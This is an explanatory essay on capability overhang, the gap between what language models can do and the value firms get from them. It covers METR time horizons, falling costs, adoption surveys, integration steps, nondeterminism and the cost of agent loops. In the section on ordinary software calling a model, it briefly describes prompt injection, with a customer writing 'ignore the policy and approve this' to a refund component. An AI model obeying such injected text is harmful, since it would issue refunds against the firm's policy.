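# Why the economic value of language models in software lags their capabilities

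## What does it mean for a model's value to lag its abilities?

Large language models, the systems behind products such as ChatGPT and Claude, can finish software tasks that take a skilled person a day or more. But most of the programs that run banks, hospitals and shops still work much as they did before these models existed. The difference between what existing models can do and what people and firms get from them is called *capability overhang*. People who build, sell and buy these systems disagree about the size of the overhang and its causes.

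METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, measures their abilities by *time horizon*, which is how long a skilled human would take to do the tasks that a model completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) proposed the measure when the best public models had time horizons of about an hour. By November 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) had reported time horizons of up to 27 hours. The later figure comes from newer, harder tasks, so the ratio between the two is rough, but time horizons have clearly increased.

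Banking gives a sense of how slowly the systems that models must work with change. *The mainframe moment* (Miller, 2026) describes banks, insurers and governments whose core systems still run on COBOL, a programming language from the middle of the twentieth century. According to Backbase's *The 57-year-old problem hiding in your core* (2026), roughly four in ten banking systems use COBOL, and that share has stayed about level for years, which suggests that banks' core systems have changed little. Backbase has a commercial interest in the subject because it sells software to banks. A bank with old code can still benefit from models, for example by putting a new assistant in front of an old ledger.

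### Models, calls and agents

A language model is a very large mathematical function. It takes some text, the *prompt*, and gives a probability for every token (a word or a piece of a word) that might come next. Software picks one token, adds it to the text and runs the function again, repeating this until the answer is complete. Developers fit the function's internal numbers to enormous amounts of text, then train it further on worked examples and on tasks whose results a computer can check.

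A program *calls* a model when it sends a prompt, usually over a network to the company that runs the model, and gets text back. The call itself doesn't change a database or move money; ordinary code has to read the reply and act on it. The model also keeps no record of the call, so the program must send the earlier text again if the next reply needs to take it into account.

Suppose a retailer's existing system handles 100,000 refund requests a year, each costing $6 of staff time, or $600,000 in all. (The retailer and its figures are invented, both here and in later examples.) A clerk reads each request, looks up the order, compares it with the refund policy and approves or refuses. A program could instead make a single call to a model, giving it the customer's message, the order record and the policy in one prompt and asking for one of three words: approve, refuse or refer. Ordinary code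 would check that the reply is one of those words and pass an approval on to the payment system. This is an example of a *model-based component*, a part of a program that calls a model at run time and acts on its output.

Some requests need more than one call to the model. Suppose a customer writes that a parcel arrived broken but gives no order number. The program can send the model a prompt that lists tools for searching orders, fetching the courier's record, writing to the customer and issuing a refund. The model replies with the name of a tool and its inputs. Ordinary code runs the tool, adds the result to the prompt and calls the model again, repeating this until the model marks the task as finished or the program reaches a limit. A model working in such a loop is an *agent*, and the code around it (prompts, tools, memory, retries and checks) is its *scaffold*. An agent can handle cases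 that nobody planned for, but it can also make a mistake partway through, such as writing to the wrong customer, before anyone has seen a final answer.

### Three kinds of use

People use models in at least three ways that touch software, and talk about "using AI" tends to run them together.

A clerk at the retailer might paste a complaint into ChatGPT and ask for a draft reply, which leaves the refund system unchanged. A programmer at the same firm might have a coding agent write a new refund form. A model helped make this software, but once the form is live it runs without one, and the same input gives the same result each time. A model becomes part of the running system only if the firm puts a call to it inside the refund system, so that every request passes through the model.

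Ben Zorn of Microsoft Research and Emery Berger of the University of Massachusetts Amherst make the same distinction on *Computer Architecture Today*, the blog of SIGARCH, a professional body for computer architects. They use "plain old software" for programs that do not call a language model at run time and "AI software" for programs that do, regardless of who or what wrote the code. They draw this distinction because engineers have spent decades building guarantees of robustness, privacy and security into plain software, and a program loses some of those guarantees when its behaviour depends on a model's output.

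Zorn and Berger give an example of a task that works in a chat but is hard to turn into software. A user gives a chatbot a research paper and the name of a university, and asks for five people there who would want to read it. This works well enough in a chat because the user knows that models make things up and can discard a bad suggestion. If a service sent the paper out automatically, nobody would be there to do that. When they wrote, Zorn and Berger saw no obvious way to make such a service robust, and they pointed out that having a person check the suggestions defeats the purpose of automating the task.

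This distinction affects how we should read the evidence. *AI's anti-change agents* (Peck, 2026) notes that there is little doubt AI has changed software engineering, though the report otherwise describes many firms with little to show for their spending. But a team that writes code twice as fast may still be producing the same kind of software as before, with no model in it. We can also infer almost nothing about how many payroll or booking systems call a model from the large number of people who chat with one at work.

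The everyday work of business software is also easy to undervalue. *What Is Software, and Will LLMs Replace It?*, an essay on the programming site tomassetti.me, describes a customer database that does not let users delete a company with open contracts, or mark a sale as won until someone has attached the contract. A model has no such rules built in. The essay predicts that most business systems will stay rule-bound, with the model as one component in a well-defined place. If that is right, a successful system could consist mostly of ordinary code and use a model for only a modest part of its work. The share of a system that a model has taken over would then be a poor measure of the value it adds.

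### What "capability overhang" has meant

Here, *capability* means what a model can do in a test when given the task, the tools and the context. *Economic value* is the benefit users and firms get from using a model, minus the cost of building, running, checking and repairing. The overhang is the difference between them. Because capability is measured in tasks completed and value in money, calculating the overhang requires first estimating what the capability would be worth in full use. For the retailer, a model that judged every request correctly and cost nothing to run would save $600,000 a year. If the retailer has not connected it to anything, the whole $600,000 is overhang.

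That definition refers to ability "in a test", which can differ from ability in real work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares task lengths extrapolated from benchmark scores with those that OpenAI and Google have published for real work inside their own companies. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated lengths are 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's. If the comparison is sound, some of the models' apparently unused ability does not exist outside test conditions.

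The term *overhang* has changed meaning over the years. AI Impacts' *Hardware overhang* (2018) describes a hardware overhang as a situation where enough computers to run many powerful AI systems already exist by the time anyone writes the software, so the first such system is soon followed by many more. In 2020, just after the release of the language model GPT-3, the forum post *Are we in an AI overhang?* applied the idea to know-how instead of hardware. It described companies as already able to build far stronger systems, but not having done so because they had not realised it was possible.

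Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, then applied the word to models that already existed. In *Import AI 310*, Clark (2022) commented on a list of 137 abilities that had appeared in language models as they grew, from arithmetic to unscrambling words. Researchers knew of those abilities only because somebody had built a test for each, and Clark worried about abilities that nobody had tested for. He made the same point when OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, saying that neither OpenAI nor its partners knew the full extent of what the model could do or how people might misuse it.

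In January 2026 OpenAI gave the phrase a commercial sense. Its *AI for self empowerment* (2026) defines the overhang as the gap between what AI systems can do and the value that people, businesses and countries capture from them at scale. Three days later OpenAI published a longer report, *Ending the Capability Overhang* (2026), which defines it more narrowly as the gap between what the tools can do and how typical users are using them. Osborne (2026), who heads the company's programme for governments, introduced the report in *How countries can end the capability overhang*. OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, said the phrase also kept coming up at the World Economic Forum in Davos that month, as Estrada (2026) reports in *There's a 'mismatch' between AI's abilities and the value companies are capturing*.

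Clark's gap closes when somebody runs the right test. But if that test uncovers a new ability, it widens OpenAI's gap, which closes when people change how they work.

OpenAI's main evidence fits its narrower definition better than its broader one. It found that the typical power user draws on about seven times as much "thinking capability" as the typical user, measured by counting reasoning tokens, the text a model generates on the way to an answer. This compares users with each other, but doesn't measure the most the models could do or what anyone gained from them. OpenAI also reports that workers who use the more advanced features say they save more time, which is closer to a measure of value, though it relies on the workers' own estimates. A diagnosis of under-use also suits OpenAI, because it earns money when people use its models more. The Decoder's *AI industry finds its 2026 narrative*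 treats the idea as a story in which OpenAI and Microsoft present users, rather than models, as the bottleneck. The diagnosis could still be right, but heavy use can't be taken as a measure of value.

### From a capable model to money saved

*Integration* is the work of connecting a model to existing data, programs, permissions and procedures so that its output has an effect. Five things must be true before a model that can judge refund requests saves the retailer any money.

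1. The component needs the data. The order, the courier's record and the current refund policy may sit in three systems, one of them decades old. Euromoney's *The world's best core banking solution 2026* lists real-time data access among the things that old systems hold back at banks, and the finance chiefs Friar met at Davos named clean data and simpler systems as conditions for going ahead.

2. The output has to be right often enough, and in a form the next program can use. Air Canada's chatbot told a customer that it was possible to book at full price and claim a bereavement discount afterwards, which contradicted the airline's published rules. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal ordered the airline to pay compensation, as tomassetti.me recounts.

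3. The component needs permission to act. Without authority to issue a payment it can only recommend one, and a clerk still has to open the case. Rob Hornby, who co-leads the consulting firm AlixPartners, told Peck that companies which might be liable for an agent's mistakes are "just stopping the activity".

4. The procedure has to change. If a supervisor must still sign every refund on Friday, a decision that takes four seconds on Monday waits until Friday.

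5. The time saved has to go somewhere. The $6 is wages, and the retailer goes on paying it until it cuts overtime, leaves a vacancy unfilled or gives the clerks other work worth doing.

Brian Elliott, an adviser at the workplace consultancy Charter, told Peck that individuals report productivity gains while their companies see no results. Trouble at the last two steps would produce this pattern. One participant at a dinner of human-resources executives had inherited a $10 million AI bill with no clear account of what the money had bought. This evidence comes from executives and from consultants who sell help with the problem, so it can show that the pattern occurs but not how common it is.

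A failure at any one step can wipe out the gain from all the others. Write *s* for the share of the staff cost that really disappears, and *C* for the yearly cost of building, running, checking and repairing the component. The retailer's net saving is then

$600,000 × *s* − *C*.

If the component has excellent data and near-perfect judgement but a clerk still rereads every case in full, *s* is close to zero while *C* is not, and the retailer is worse off than before. A component that costs $150,000 a year has to remove a quarter of the staff cost to break even. The formula leaves out the benefit to customers of getting their money in a minute instead of a week, which does not show up in the staff budget.

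A person chatting with a model supplies most of these steps without noticing. A clerk who pastes a complaint into a chatbot has already fetched the data, has the authority to send a reply, and will read the draft before sending it. Software with a model inside it has no such person, so somebody has to build or negotiate each step separately. This is one reason a chatbot can spread through an office in weeks while the office's refund system stays the same.

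One claim is that language models have so far changed existing computer systems little, and that most of those systems would stay much as they are if model progress stopped today. Some people attribute the gap between the models' abilities and their value to slow adoption. If they are right, today's models would go on adding value for years after progress stopped. Others think the models still lack abilities that the work requires, in which case much of the gap would remain.

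## How large is the gap, and how well can it be measured?

Researchers measure models' capabilities in hours of skilled work or in dollars per test question. They mostly measure use as the percentage of firms that use AI, and evidence about benefits comes largely from what executives report. These figures can't give the gap a dollar value, but they can show roughly how fast capabilities, use and reported benefits are changing, and whether the firms that see no benefit from AI are mostly the ones that don't use it.

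### What models can do

Kinniment and colleagues estimate that time horizons double about every 3.6 months, or grow about tenfold a year. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the basic method. METR hires skilled professionals to attempt each task and averages the times of those who succeed. It then gives a model several attempts at the same tasks, fits a curve relating the model's chance of success to the human time, and reads the time horizon off that curve.

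A time horizon of 27 hours therefore describes how hard the tasks are, not how long the model works on them. Agents are usually several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. A model's chance of success also varies among tasks of the same length, rather than being 50% on each one. GPT-5, which OpenAI released in 2025, had a time horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that took people between 90 minutes and three hours, it succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third and had mixed results on the rest. A firm that wants to automate a particular job can't learn from the time horizon which of these groups the job falls into.

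The professionals also start each task without background knowledge, as a new contractor would, so someone who already knew the project would often be faster. Most of the tasks have clear instructions and a result that a program can score, but the November update added some that don't, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). METR asked models to design new tests of AI systems, and its staff judged none of the designs useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

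Two reanalyses suggest that the trend is more reliable than the individual numbers. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) allowed for uncertainty in how long people take to complete the tasks. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but a systematic error as large as the spread between individual people would shift the time horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. With an error of that size, the newest figure of 27 hours could be 12 hours or 62.

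*On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) examines the usual assumption that equal multiples of human time are equal steps in difficulty for a model. In results from 26 models on 228 tasks, Fithian found that difficulty barely rises between tasks that take people 2 minutes and tasks that take 30. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. Outside that range the assumption holds fairly well, so correcting for this mostly affects comparisons with older, weaker models.

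Results from real work are lower. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) covers tasks that the company's researchers gave to coding agents. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026), the agents finished 46% of two-to-four-hour tasks without human help in October, up from 23% in March, and 35% of four-to-eight-hour tasks, up from 13%. Success also depended heavily on the kind of work, with OpenAI estimating rates of 79% for monitoring training runs and 25% for writing the code that runs finished models for users.

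These rates have risen quickly, but they are far below what a 27-hour time horizon would suggest. They also change slowly with task length, so agents are much more reliable only on much shorter tasks. If we extend the line through October's two rates to shorter tasks, agents reach 80% success on tasks of roughly 15 minutes. Naam's comparison implies about 12 minutes for OpenAI, but it uses the same company data, so it doesn't independently confirm the estimate.

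Naam considers the objection that some real tasks may be impossible, which would matter a lot at high success rates. If a tenth of the tasks were impossible, the agents would need to succeed on almost nine in ten of the others to reach 80% overall. Even so, it would be a mistake to value the overhang as if every firm could delegate 27 hours of its own work to a model.

### What it costs to run them

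*AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026) tracks the lowest cost of reaching a given score on five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games over three years. That cost fell by about 47% a quarter, or 13-fold a year. A score of 75% on GPQA Diamond, a multiple-choice exam in PhD-level science, cost about 30 cents a question in January 2025. Less than 18 months later, it cost 0.04 cents.

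The price of reaching a given score falls fastest just after a model first reaches it, at a rate of about 75-fold a year, and the rate slows to about fivefold a year two years later. *The Price of Progress* (2025) gives a lower overall estimate, between fivefold and tenfold a year. It also reports that much of the progress on advanced benchmarks has required more expensive models. A firm that always buys the strongest model may therefore see little or no fall in its bill.

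Cheaper models don't necessarily make a model-based component much cheaper. Suppose the retailer's refund component costs $150,000 a year, of which $2,000 goes on calls to the model, or two cents a request. A 13-fold price cut saves about $1,850, just over 1% of the total. Falling prices matter most for uses that need long chains of calls. If the retailer used an agent that made a dollar's worth of model calls per request, the same price cut would save over $92,000.

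In a comment on Roodman and Bye's article, a reader named Mira pointed out that completing open-ended work also takes retries, a scaffold, checks and a person to sign off. Mira expects the total cost to fall much more slowly than the benchmark price.

### How many firms use AI

The US Census Bureau asks about AI in its Business Trends and Outlook Survey. The survey has a panel of 1.2 million businesses, and the Bureau sends it to about 200,000 of them every two weeks, so each business answers once in twelve weeks (Willison, *The U.S. Census Bureau and "Super Intelligence"*, 2026). The results represent all US businesses with employees except farms (Newsroom America, *Census Bureau Releases New Business Trends and Outlook Survey Data*, 2026).

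Until November 2025 the Bureau asked whether a business had used AI in the past two weeks "in producing goods or services". *AI and Employment* (Tabarrok, 2026) reports that the share answering yes rose from 3.7% in September 2023 to about 10% in late 2025. The Bureau then changed the question to cover AI "in any of its business functions", and the share jumped to about 18%. A bakery whose owner wrote job adverts with a chatbot could truthfully have answered no to the old question and yes to the new one. Treating the two series as one therefore shows a surge in adoption that came from the change in wording.

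Under the broader question, use has grown steadily. *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*, by the data consultancy Kent Applied, puts the share of all US businesses using AI at 17.3% in November 2025 and 24.6% by early October 2026. That is a rise of about two fifths in eleven months, while at METR's current pace time horizons grew roughly eightfold. The comparison is a little unfair, because a share of firms can't pass 100% and a time horizon has no ceiling, but three quarters of businesses still reported no use at all.

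Large firms are much more likely to use AI than small ones. Willison averaged the six most recent surveys and got 40.7% for businesses with 250 or more employees, 33.5% for those with 100 to 249 and 27.9% for those with 50 to 99. Rates for smaller businesses are all between 21% and 24%, and those with one to four employees are slightly ahead of those with five to nineteen.

Most businesses are small, so the share of firms that use AI understates the share of people who work at one that does. *Census Data Show AI Spreading Inside Firms Before It Shows in Layoffs*, an article from the partly AI-written news site The Culled Criterion, describes Census research covering late 2025 and early 2026. In that research, 18% of firms used AI, or 32% when firms were weighted by employment. But the weighted figure counts everyone at a 10,000-person company even if only one department uses AI.

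It is easy to read too much into small changes in these figures. In September 2025 the investment firm Apollo published a chart of the Census data in which AI use at the largest firms seemed to be declining, from about 14% in July to 12% in August. Under the new question, the rate for the same group rose from about 30% in February 2026 to about 40% in October. The two sets of figures can't be compared directly because the question changed, but a lasting decline looks unlikely.

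A change in the survey's wording may cause another break in the data. Since 19 October 2026, following an executive order, the Bureau has asked businesses about "Super Intelligence or SI", with a note that this was formerly called AI. Some respondents may hesitate to describe an ordinary chatbot as superintelligence, which would lower the measured rate even if use stayed the same. The October figures above come from the older wording.

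### Why payment data give a higher figure

FRED Blog's *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026), from the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis, reports that more than half of businesses paid for an AI product or service in September 2026. The figure comes from Ramp, which provides company cards and expense software and can see what its customers spend with AI companies. The post refers to "all businesses", but the data series titles refer to "Ramp Businesses", a much narrower group.

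Even if Ramp's customers differ from other firms in size, that alone can't explain a figure above half. Size does affect adoption, but even the largest firms in the Census data are at about 41%. Industry probably matters more, since FRED Blog notes that adoption varies more by industry than by size and is highest in software, publishing and finance. Firms that choose a newer company to manage their expenses may also be quicker to try other new software.

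The two sources also count different things. A firm can pay for a subscription that nobody has used in the past two weeks, or that the person filling in the Census form doesn't know about. Ramp's data also miss free tools and AI features inside other software, but these omissions would make Ramp's figure too low, so they can't explain why it is higher than the Census figure. The Census rate is the better guide to American business as a whole, while Ramp's data are more useful for showing which firms spend money on AI and which AI companies they pay.

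### What executives have noticed

Firms can use AI without benefiting from it, so surveys of its effects come closer to measuring economic value than surveys of use. For *Firm Data on AI* (2026), Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues worked with central banks to survey executives at nearly 6,000 firms in the United States, the United Kingdom, Germany and Australia between November 2025 and January 2026. They asked about AI use, its effects over the past three years and expectations for the next three.

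On average, 69% of the firms used AI, most commonly to generate text with language models. The Census figure for roughly the same months was 18%. Part of the difference must come from who answered and how the researchers worded the question. Yotzov and colleagues note that recent estimates of adoption differ by more than a factor of ten, so a single adoption rate means little unless readers know which question the respondents answered.

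The answers about effects were much more uniform. More than 90% of the executives reported no effect of AI on employment at their firm over three years, and 89% reported no effect on labour productivity, which the survey defined as sales per employee. If every firm that noticed a productivity effect was also a user, the sample divides roughly like this:

- 31% of firms did not use AI.
- 58% used it and reported no effect on productivity.
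- 11% used it and reported some effect.

The middle group, firms that had adopted AI in some form but had seen no benefit from it, is the largest. It outnumbers the firms in this sample that had not adopted AI, so getting those firms to start would close only part of the gap. But the adopters may use AI very little. The executives who answered used it themselves for an average of 1.5 hours a week, and a firm would count as a user even if only one department used it to write marketing text.

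A finding of "no effect" does not rule out some value. The three years began when models were far weaker and ended before most of the models of 2026 existed. A firm whose staff each save a few minutes a day would struggle to detect the gain in sales per employee, and measured productivity can fall while a firm invests in new technology. Faster customer service may not show up in sales either. The survey is good evidence against large gains at most firms by the start of 2026, but weak evidence about small ones.

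Census data show a similar pattern for jobs. Tabarrok reports that between November 2025 and February 2026, 95.7% of businesses told the Bureau that AI had not changed their total employment in the past six months, while 2.3% reported an increase and 2.0% a decrease. Much of the 95.7% consists of businesses that don't use AI. The small percentages are also noisy. When the Bureau first asked the question two years earlier, 5.4% of businesses reported a change in employment, though only about 5% were using AI.

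The executives in the four-country survey expect more from the next three years. On average, they predict that AI will raise productivity by 1.4% and output by 0.8%, and cut employment by 0.7%. American executives predict a larger productivity gain of 2.25%. Employees in the United States, who answered the same questions, expect AI to increase employment at their firms by 0.5%. Among the executives, 69% said their firms already used AI and 75% expect their firms to be using it within three years, so most of the gain they predict would have to come from firms that use it now.

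These predictions may be no better than anyone else's. Yotzov and colleagues argue that executives know their own firms well, but also warn that nobody can forecast AI's effects reliably. Spread over three years, 1.4% is less than half a percentage point a year. That is worthwhile after a long period of weak growth, but small compared with a tenfold yearly increase in time horizons.

McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026* (2026) is more favourable, with 37% of companies reporting some effect of AI on operating profit. The two surveys don't necessarily conflict, because a firm that stops paying an outside agency for translations raises its profit without changing its sales per employee. McKinsey also sells advice on getting more out of AI, so it benefits from a finding that a minority of companies have gained and the rest have yet to catch up.

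### Revenue as a measure of value

AI companies' revenue measures what customers pay for a model, which can be very different from what they gain from it. Revenue still looks like a more objective measure, since customers who keep paying presumably expect to get their money's worth.

A component that costs $150,000 a year leaves the retailer $150,000 better off if it removes half of the staff cost, and $150,000 worse off if it removes none. The model's supplier earns $2,000 either way.

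Revenue also leaves out the value that people get from free versions, and any value that paying users get beyond the price. When prices fall, revenue can shrink while the benefit to customers grows. Revenue can also overstate value, since firms pay for trials that fail, as with the $10 million bill that nobody at Peck's dinner could account for. Another commenter on Roodman and Bye's article, Nils Lehr, points out that investors have been covering large losses at AI companies, so part of the fall in prices may be a subsidy, in which case investors are paying for some of what customers gain. Growing revenue is decent evidence that customers want the product, but it doesn't show how much of the overhang has closed.

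### How much software has a model inside it?

None of these measures counts model-based components, which are the subject of the claim that models have changed existing computer systems little. The newest version of the Census question lists customer-service agents and automated pricing as examples of use, alongside marketing and coding, but a yes answer does not distinguish among them. In the four-country survey, "text generation" could mean a person using a chatbot or a program that writes thousands of letters overnight.

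The table lists four things the retailer might do and how each would appear in the data. It assumes that the retailer is a Ramp customer and that whoever answers the Census form knows what the firm uses.

| What the retailer does | Counts as using AI for the Census? | Counts as paying for AI in Ramp's data? | Does the refund system call a model? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A clerk drafts replies with a free chatbot | Yes | No | No |
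| It buys refund software with a model built in | Yes | No | Yes |
| It pays an AI company for a coding agent | Yes | Yes | No |
| Its own refund program calls a model it pays for | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The free chatbot and the bought-in refund software look identical in both sets of data, although only the software puts a model in the refund system. The same is true of the coding agent and the retailer's own component. Combining the two sets of data doesn't help distinguish the cases in either pair.

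For a direct measure, researchers could sample the programs that handle refunds, payroll or bookings and record what share of transactions passes through a model, and in how many of those the model's output takes effect without a person checking it. The Census count of firms can't replace this measure, because it would show the same rise from 17% to 25% whether all of those firms had put a model into their main systems or none had.

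## What changes when ordinary software calls a language model?

Suppose a customer tells the retailer that an $80 kettle arrived with a cracked lid and asks for a refund. If the refund component calls a model once, the request goes through seven steps.

1. The program gathers the context: the order, the courier's record and the refund policy. A database returns the record that matches the order number, or an error if there isn't one. If a relevant fact is missing from the prompt, a model may guess it instead of reporting an error.

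2. It builds the prompt by joining the policy, the records and the customer's message. Ordinary systems can keep instructions apart from data, and processors even have a setting that stops them from running data as code. As Zorn and Berger point out on Computer Architecture Today, a model gets both in the same text and can't easily tell them apart. A customer could therefore write "ignore the policy and approve this", which is an attack known as *prompt injection*.

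3. It calls the model. An ordinary function usually gives the same result for the same input within milliseconds. A model may take seconds and give a different answer next time.

4. It parses the reply. Ordinary code can reject anything except "approve", "refuse" or "refer", but it can't tell whether the model chose the right word.

5. It checks the decision against fixed rules, such as whether the order exists and whether the customer has already had a refund. No such rule can establish that the lid was cracked.

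6. It acts. Payment software can guarantee that a repeated instruction doesn't pay the customer twice, but this doesn't make the decision to pay correct.

7. It logs the prompt, the reply, the model version and the action. An engineer can usually reproduce a fault in ordinary code by running the logged input again. With a model, the second run may give the right answer and leave the fault unexplained.

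Engineers can reduce most of these problems, but the remedies cost money, speed or staff time.

### Why the same request can get different answers

Some of the variation is deliberate. Software normally picks each token at random, favouring the more likely ones, and a setting called *temperature* controls how strongly it favours them. At temperature zero it always picks the most likely token, so the same prompt should produce the same text, but in practice the text often still varies.

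The underlying reason is rounding. Running a model involves a huge number of additions, and because computers store numbers to a limited precision, the order of those additions can change the total. If a computer adds 0.1 to 10²⁰ and then subtracts 10²⁰, it gets 0, because rounding loses the 0.1. If it subtracts 10²⁰ from 10²⁰ first and then adds 0.1, it gets 0.1.

Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (Horace He, September 2025) shows that the calculations that generate text don't normally depend on which parallel part of a chip finishes first. Repeating the same matrix multiplication 1,000 times on a graphics chip gave identical results every time. Unpredictable finishing times are therefore not the main reason that the order varies, although many engineers assumed they were.

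The main cause is that a server processes requests from many users together in a batch, and the batch size depends on how busy the server is. The low-level code splits up its sums differently for different batch sizes, so the kettle request may get slightly different rounding at noon and at midnight. If two tokens are almost equally likely, that difference can change which one ranks higher, and the rest of the reply then builds on a different token.

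Horace He's team gave the model Qwen3-235B the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero. They got 80 different replies, and the most common one appeared 78 times. All 1,000 replies were identical for the first 102 tokens. At the next token, 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight gave it as "New York City".

The team then replaced the low-level code with a version that adds numbers in the same order whatever the batch size, and all 1,000 replies were identical. This made the server slower. In a speed test with a smaller model, producing 1,000 short replies took 55 seconds instead of 26, or 42 after some improvements.

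Later work has reduced the overhead but not eliminated it. *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026) puts it at about 34% in SGLang, a widely used program for running models. But *LLM-42* (2026) found that when one of 11 simultaneous requests needed a repeatable answer, total output fell by 56%, because the whole batch had to use the slower code. *CoRun* (2026) instead pads each batch to a fixed shape, and produces 15% to 324% more output than the batch-invariant method. All of these methods require control of the server, which a retailer calling a hosted model doesn't have.

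This variation probably matters most for borderline cases. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) found that numerical noise has a negligible effect on tokens with probabilities near 0 or 1, but a significant effect on those between 0.2 and 0.8. If a model gives "approve" a probability of 99.9%, the customer should get the same answer at any hour.

The retailer can also save the first decision under the request's number and reuse it if the program has to retry. This takes almost no extra work and prevents one request from getting both a refusal and an approval. Two customers with the same complaint can still get different decisions, and even a perfectly repeatable model can make the same mistake every time.

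### How much the wording matters

Models can also respond differently to prompts that mean the same thing. *Prompt-agnostic Language Models* (2026) reviews the evidence, including a 2024 experiment in which changing only formatting, such as spacing and capital letters, shifted accuracy by up to 76 percentage points. In *A Single Character can Make or Break Your LLM Evals* (2025), changing only the separator between the examples in a prompt could shift accuracy by 30 points.

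These figures are the largest gaps researchers found, so they are a poor guide to the effect of a typical edit. *Language Modeling and Understanding Through Paraphrase Generation and Detection* (2026) found median gains of just over 1% from changing a prompt's vocabulary or syntax. But one type of change improved summaries by 23.6% for the model Command R+ and made them about 16% worse for two smaller models. A prompt that works well with one model may therefore need rewriting for another.

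More recent systems may be less sensitive to how a prompt is worded. When *KairosAgent* (2026) reworded an agent's instructions for using its tools, accuracy changed by at most 1.95 points across three subject areas. This result covers one system and one set of instructions, so developers still have to test their own prompts.

The retailer can control the wording of its own instructions but not of its customers' messages. *LLMs Show Surface-Form Brittleness Under Paraphrase Stress Tests* (2025) rephrased multiple-choice science questions and found that the accuracy of two small models fell by 6 to 10 points. If larger models have even some of this weakness, two customers with equally good claims could get different decisions because one writes less conventionally. Tests therefore need to include real messages, with their spelling mistakes and missing details, and someone has to collect and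 judge them.

### Output that fits the format but is wrong

The program that receives a model's output usually needs it in an exact format. *Constrained decoding* guarantees this. Before picking each token, the software sets the probability of every token that can't lead to a valid reply to zero. If the only valid replies are "approve", "refuse" and "refer", the model can't produce an apology or a fourth option.

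A required format doesn't guarantee that the content of the reply is correct. If the reply includes a refund amount, the format can require a number, but $800 meets that requirement even when the correct refund is $80. Ordinary code can catch that mistake by comparing the amount with the order, but it can't detect that the model has misread the policy and approved an $80 refund for a customer who broke the lid.

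A badly chosen format can force an error. If the customer wants a replacement lid but the format allows only "approve" and "refuse", the software has to return one of them, and the log will show a valid decision. Adding a "refer" option helps, but a clerk then has to handle those cases.

*From Prompt Engineering to Programmatic Prompting* (Dingler, 2026) reports that constraining a model's output to a format can also make its reasoning worse. The alternative is to let the model write freely and have ordinary code repair the result to fit the format. This also works with any provider, but the repair code may have to guess what a malformed reply meant. For a refund decision, it would be safer to reject the reply and call the model again, though the second call makes the wait longer.

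### What a loop costs

Because a model keeps no record of earlier calls, an agent's program resends the whole history at every step. Suppose an agent takes 20 steps to settle a difficult refund, and each step adds 2,000 tokens of messages, records and tool results. The model reads 2,000 tokens at the first step, 4,000 at the second and 40,000 at the last. The total is

2,000 × (1 + 2 + ... + 20) = 2,000 × 210 = 420,000 tokens.

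If the model read each token only once, it would read 40,000. The total grows roughly with the square of the number of steps, so an agent that takes 40 steps reads 1.64 million tokens, almost four times as many.

*Prompt caching* avoids most of the repeated work. The server stores its intermediate calculations for the part of the prompt it has already processed, then processes only the added text. The program still sends the full history, but the provider charges much less for the stored part. According to Anthropic's *Pricing*, storing tokens for five minutes costs 1.25 times the normal input price, and reading them back costs a tenth of the normal input price or less.

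In the example, the server stores 40,000 tokens once and reads a total of 380,000 tokens from the cache, counting repeats. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* lists prices of $8 per million input tokens, $40 per million output tokens and $0.20 per million tokens read from the cache. Without caching, the input costs $3.36. With caching, storage costs $0.40, assuming the usual storage charge applies, and reading costs about $0.08.

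The table adds the cost of output, assuming the model writes 300 of the 2,000 tokens at each step. It also includes Anthropic's mid-priced Claude Sonnet 5.5 and OpenAI's cheap GPT-6 Luna, whose prices come from *OpenAI releases GPT-6 Sol and Luna models* (Franzen, 2026).

| Model | Input / output price per million tokens | One 20-step request, no caching | The same request with caching | 100,000 requests with caching |
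|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | $8 / $40 | $3.60 | $0.72 | $71,600 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | $2 / $10 | $0.90 | $0.24 | $23,600 |
| GPT-6 Luna | $0.10 / $0.50 | $0.045 | not calculated | not calculated |

OpenAI's strongest public model, GPT-6.2 Astra, has the same input and output prices as Fable 5.2, but *GPT‑6.2 Astra and GPT‑6.2 Sol* (Willison, 2026) lists a higher price for cached tokens, $0.40 per million.

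If the retailer ran the Fable agent on all 100,000 requests without caching, it would pay $360,000, or 60% of the staff cost it hopes to save. Caching would cut this to 12%. A better design would handle ordinary requests with a single call and use the agent only when that call returns "refer". If a tenth of requests needed the agent, the agent would cost about $7,200 a year with caching.

Several things can push the bill back up.

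- Caching doesn't make output cheaper. If the model also writes 2,000 tokens of reasoning at each step, that adds $1.60 per request at Fable's price, even if the program discards the reasoning afterwards.
- The stored calculations expire. If the agent writes to the customer after step 10 and waits a day for a reply, the server has to process and store 22,000 tokens again at step 11, which adds about 20 cents.
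- Descriptions of tools count as input. Anthropic's tools for operating a web browser add about 6,600 tokens to every call, or 132,000 over 20 steps. Without caching, those descriptions would cost more than a dollar per request.

*Same Request, Different Answer* (2026) cites an evaluation of long-running agents in which caching cut costs by 41% to 80%. The Fable example is at the top of that range because the model generates little text.

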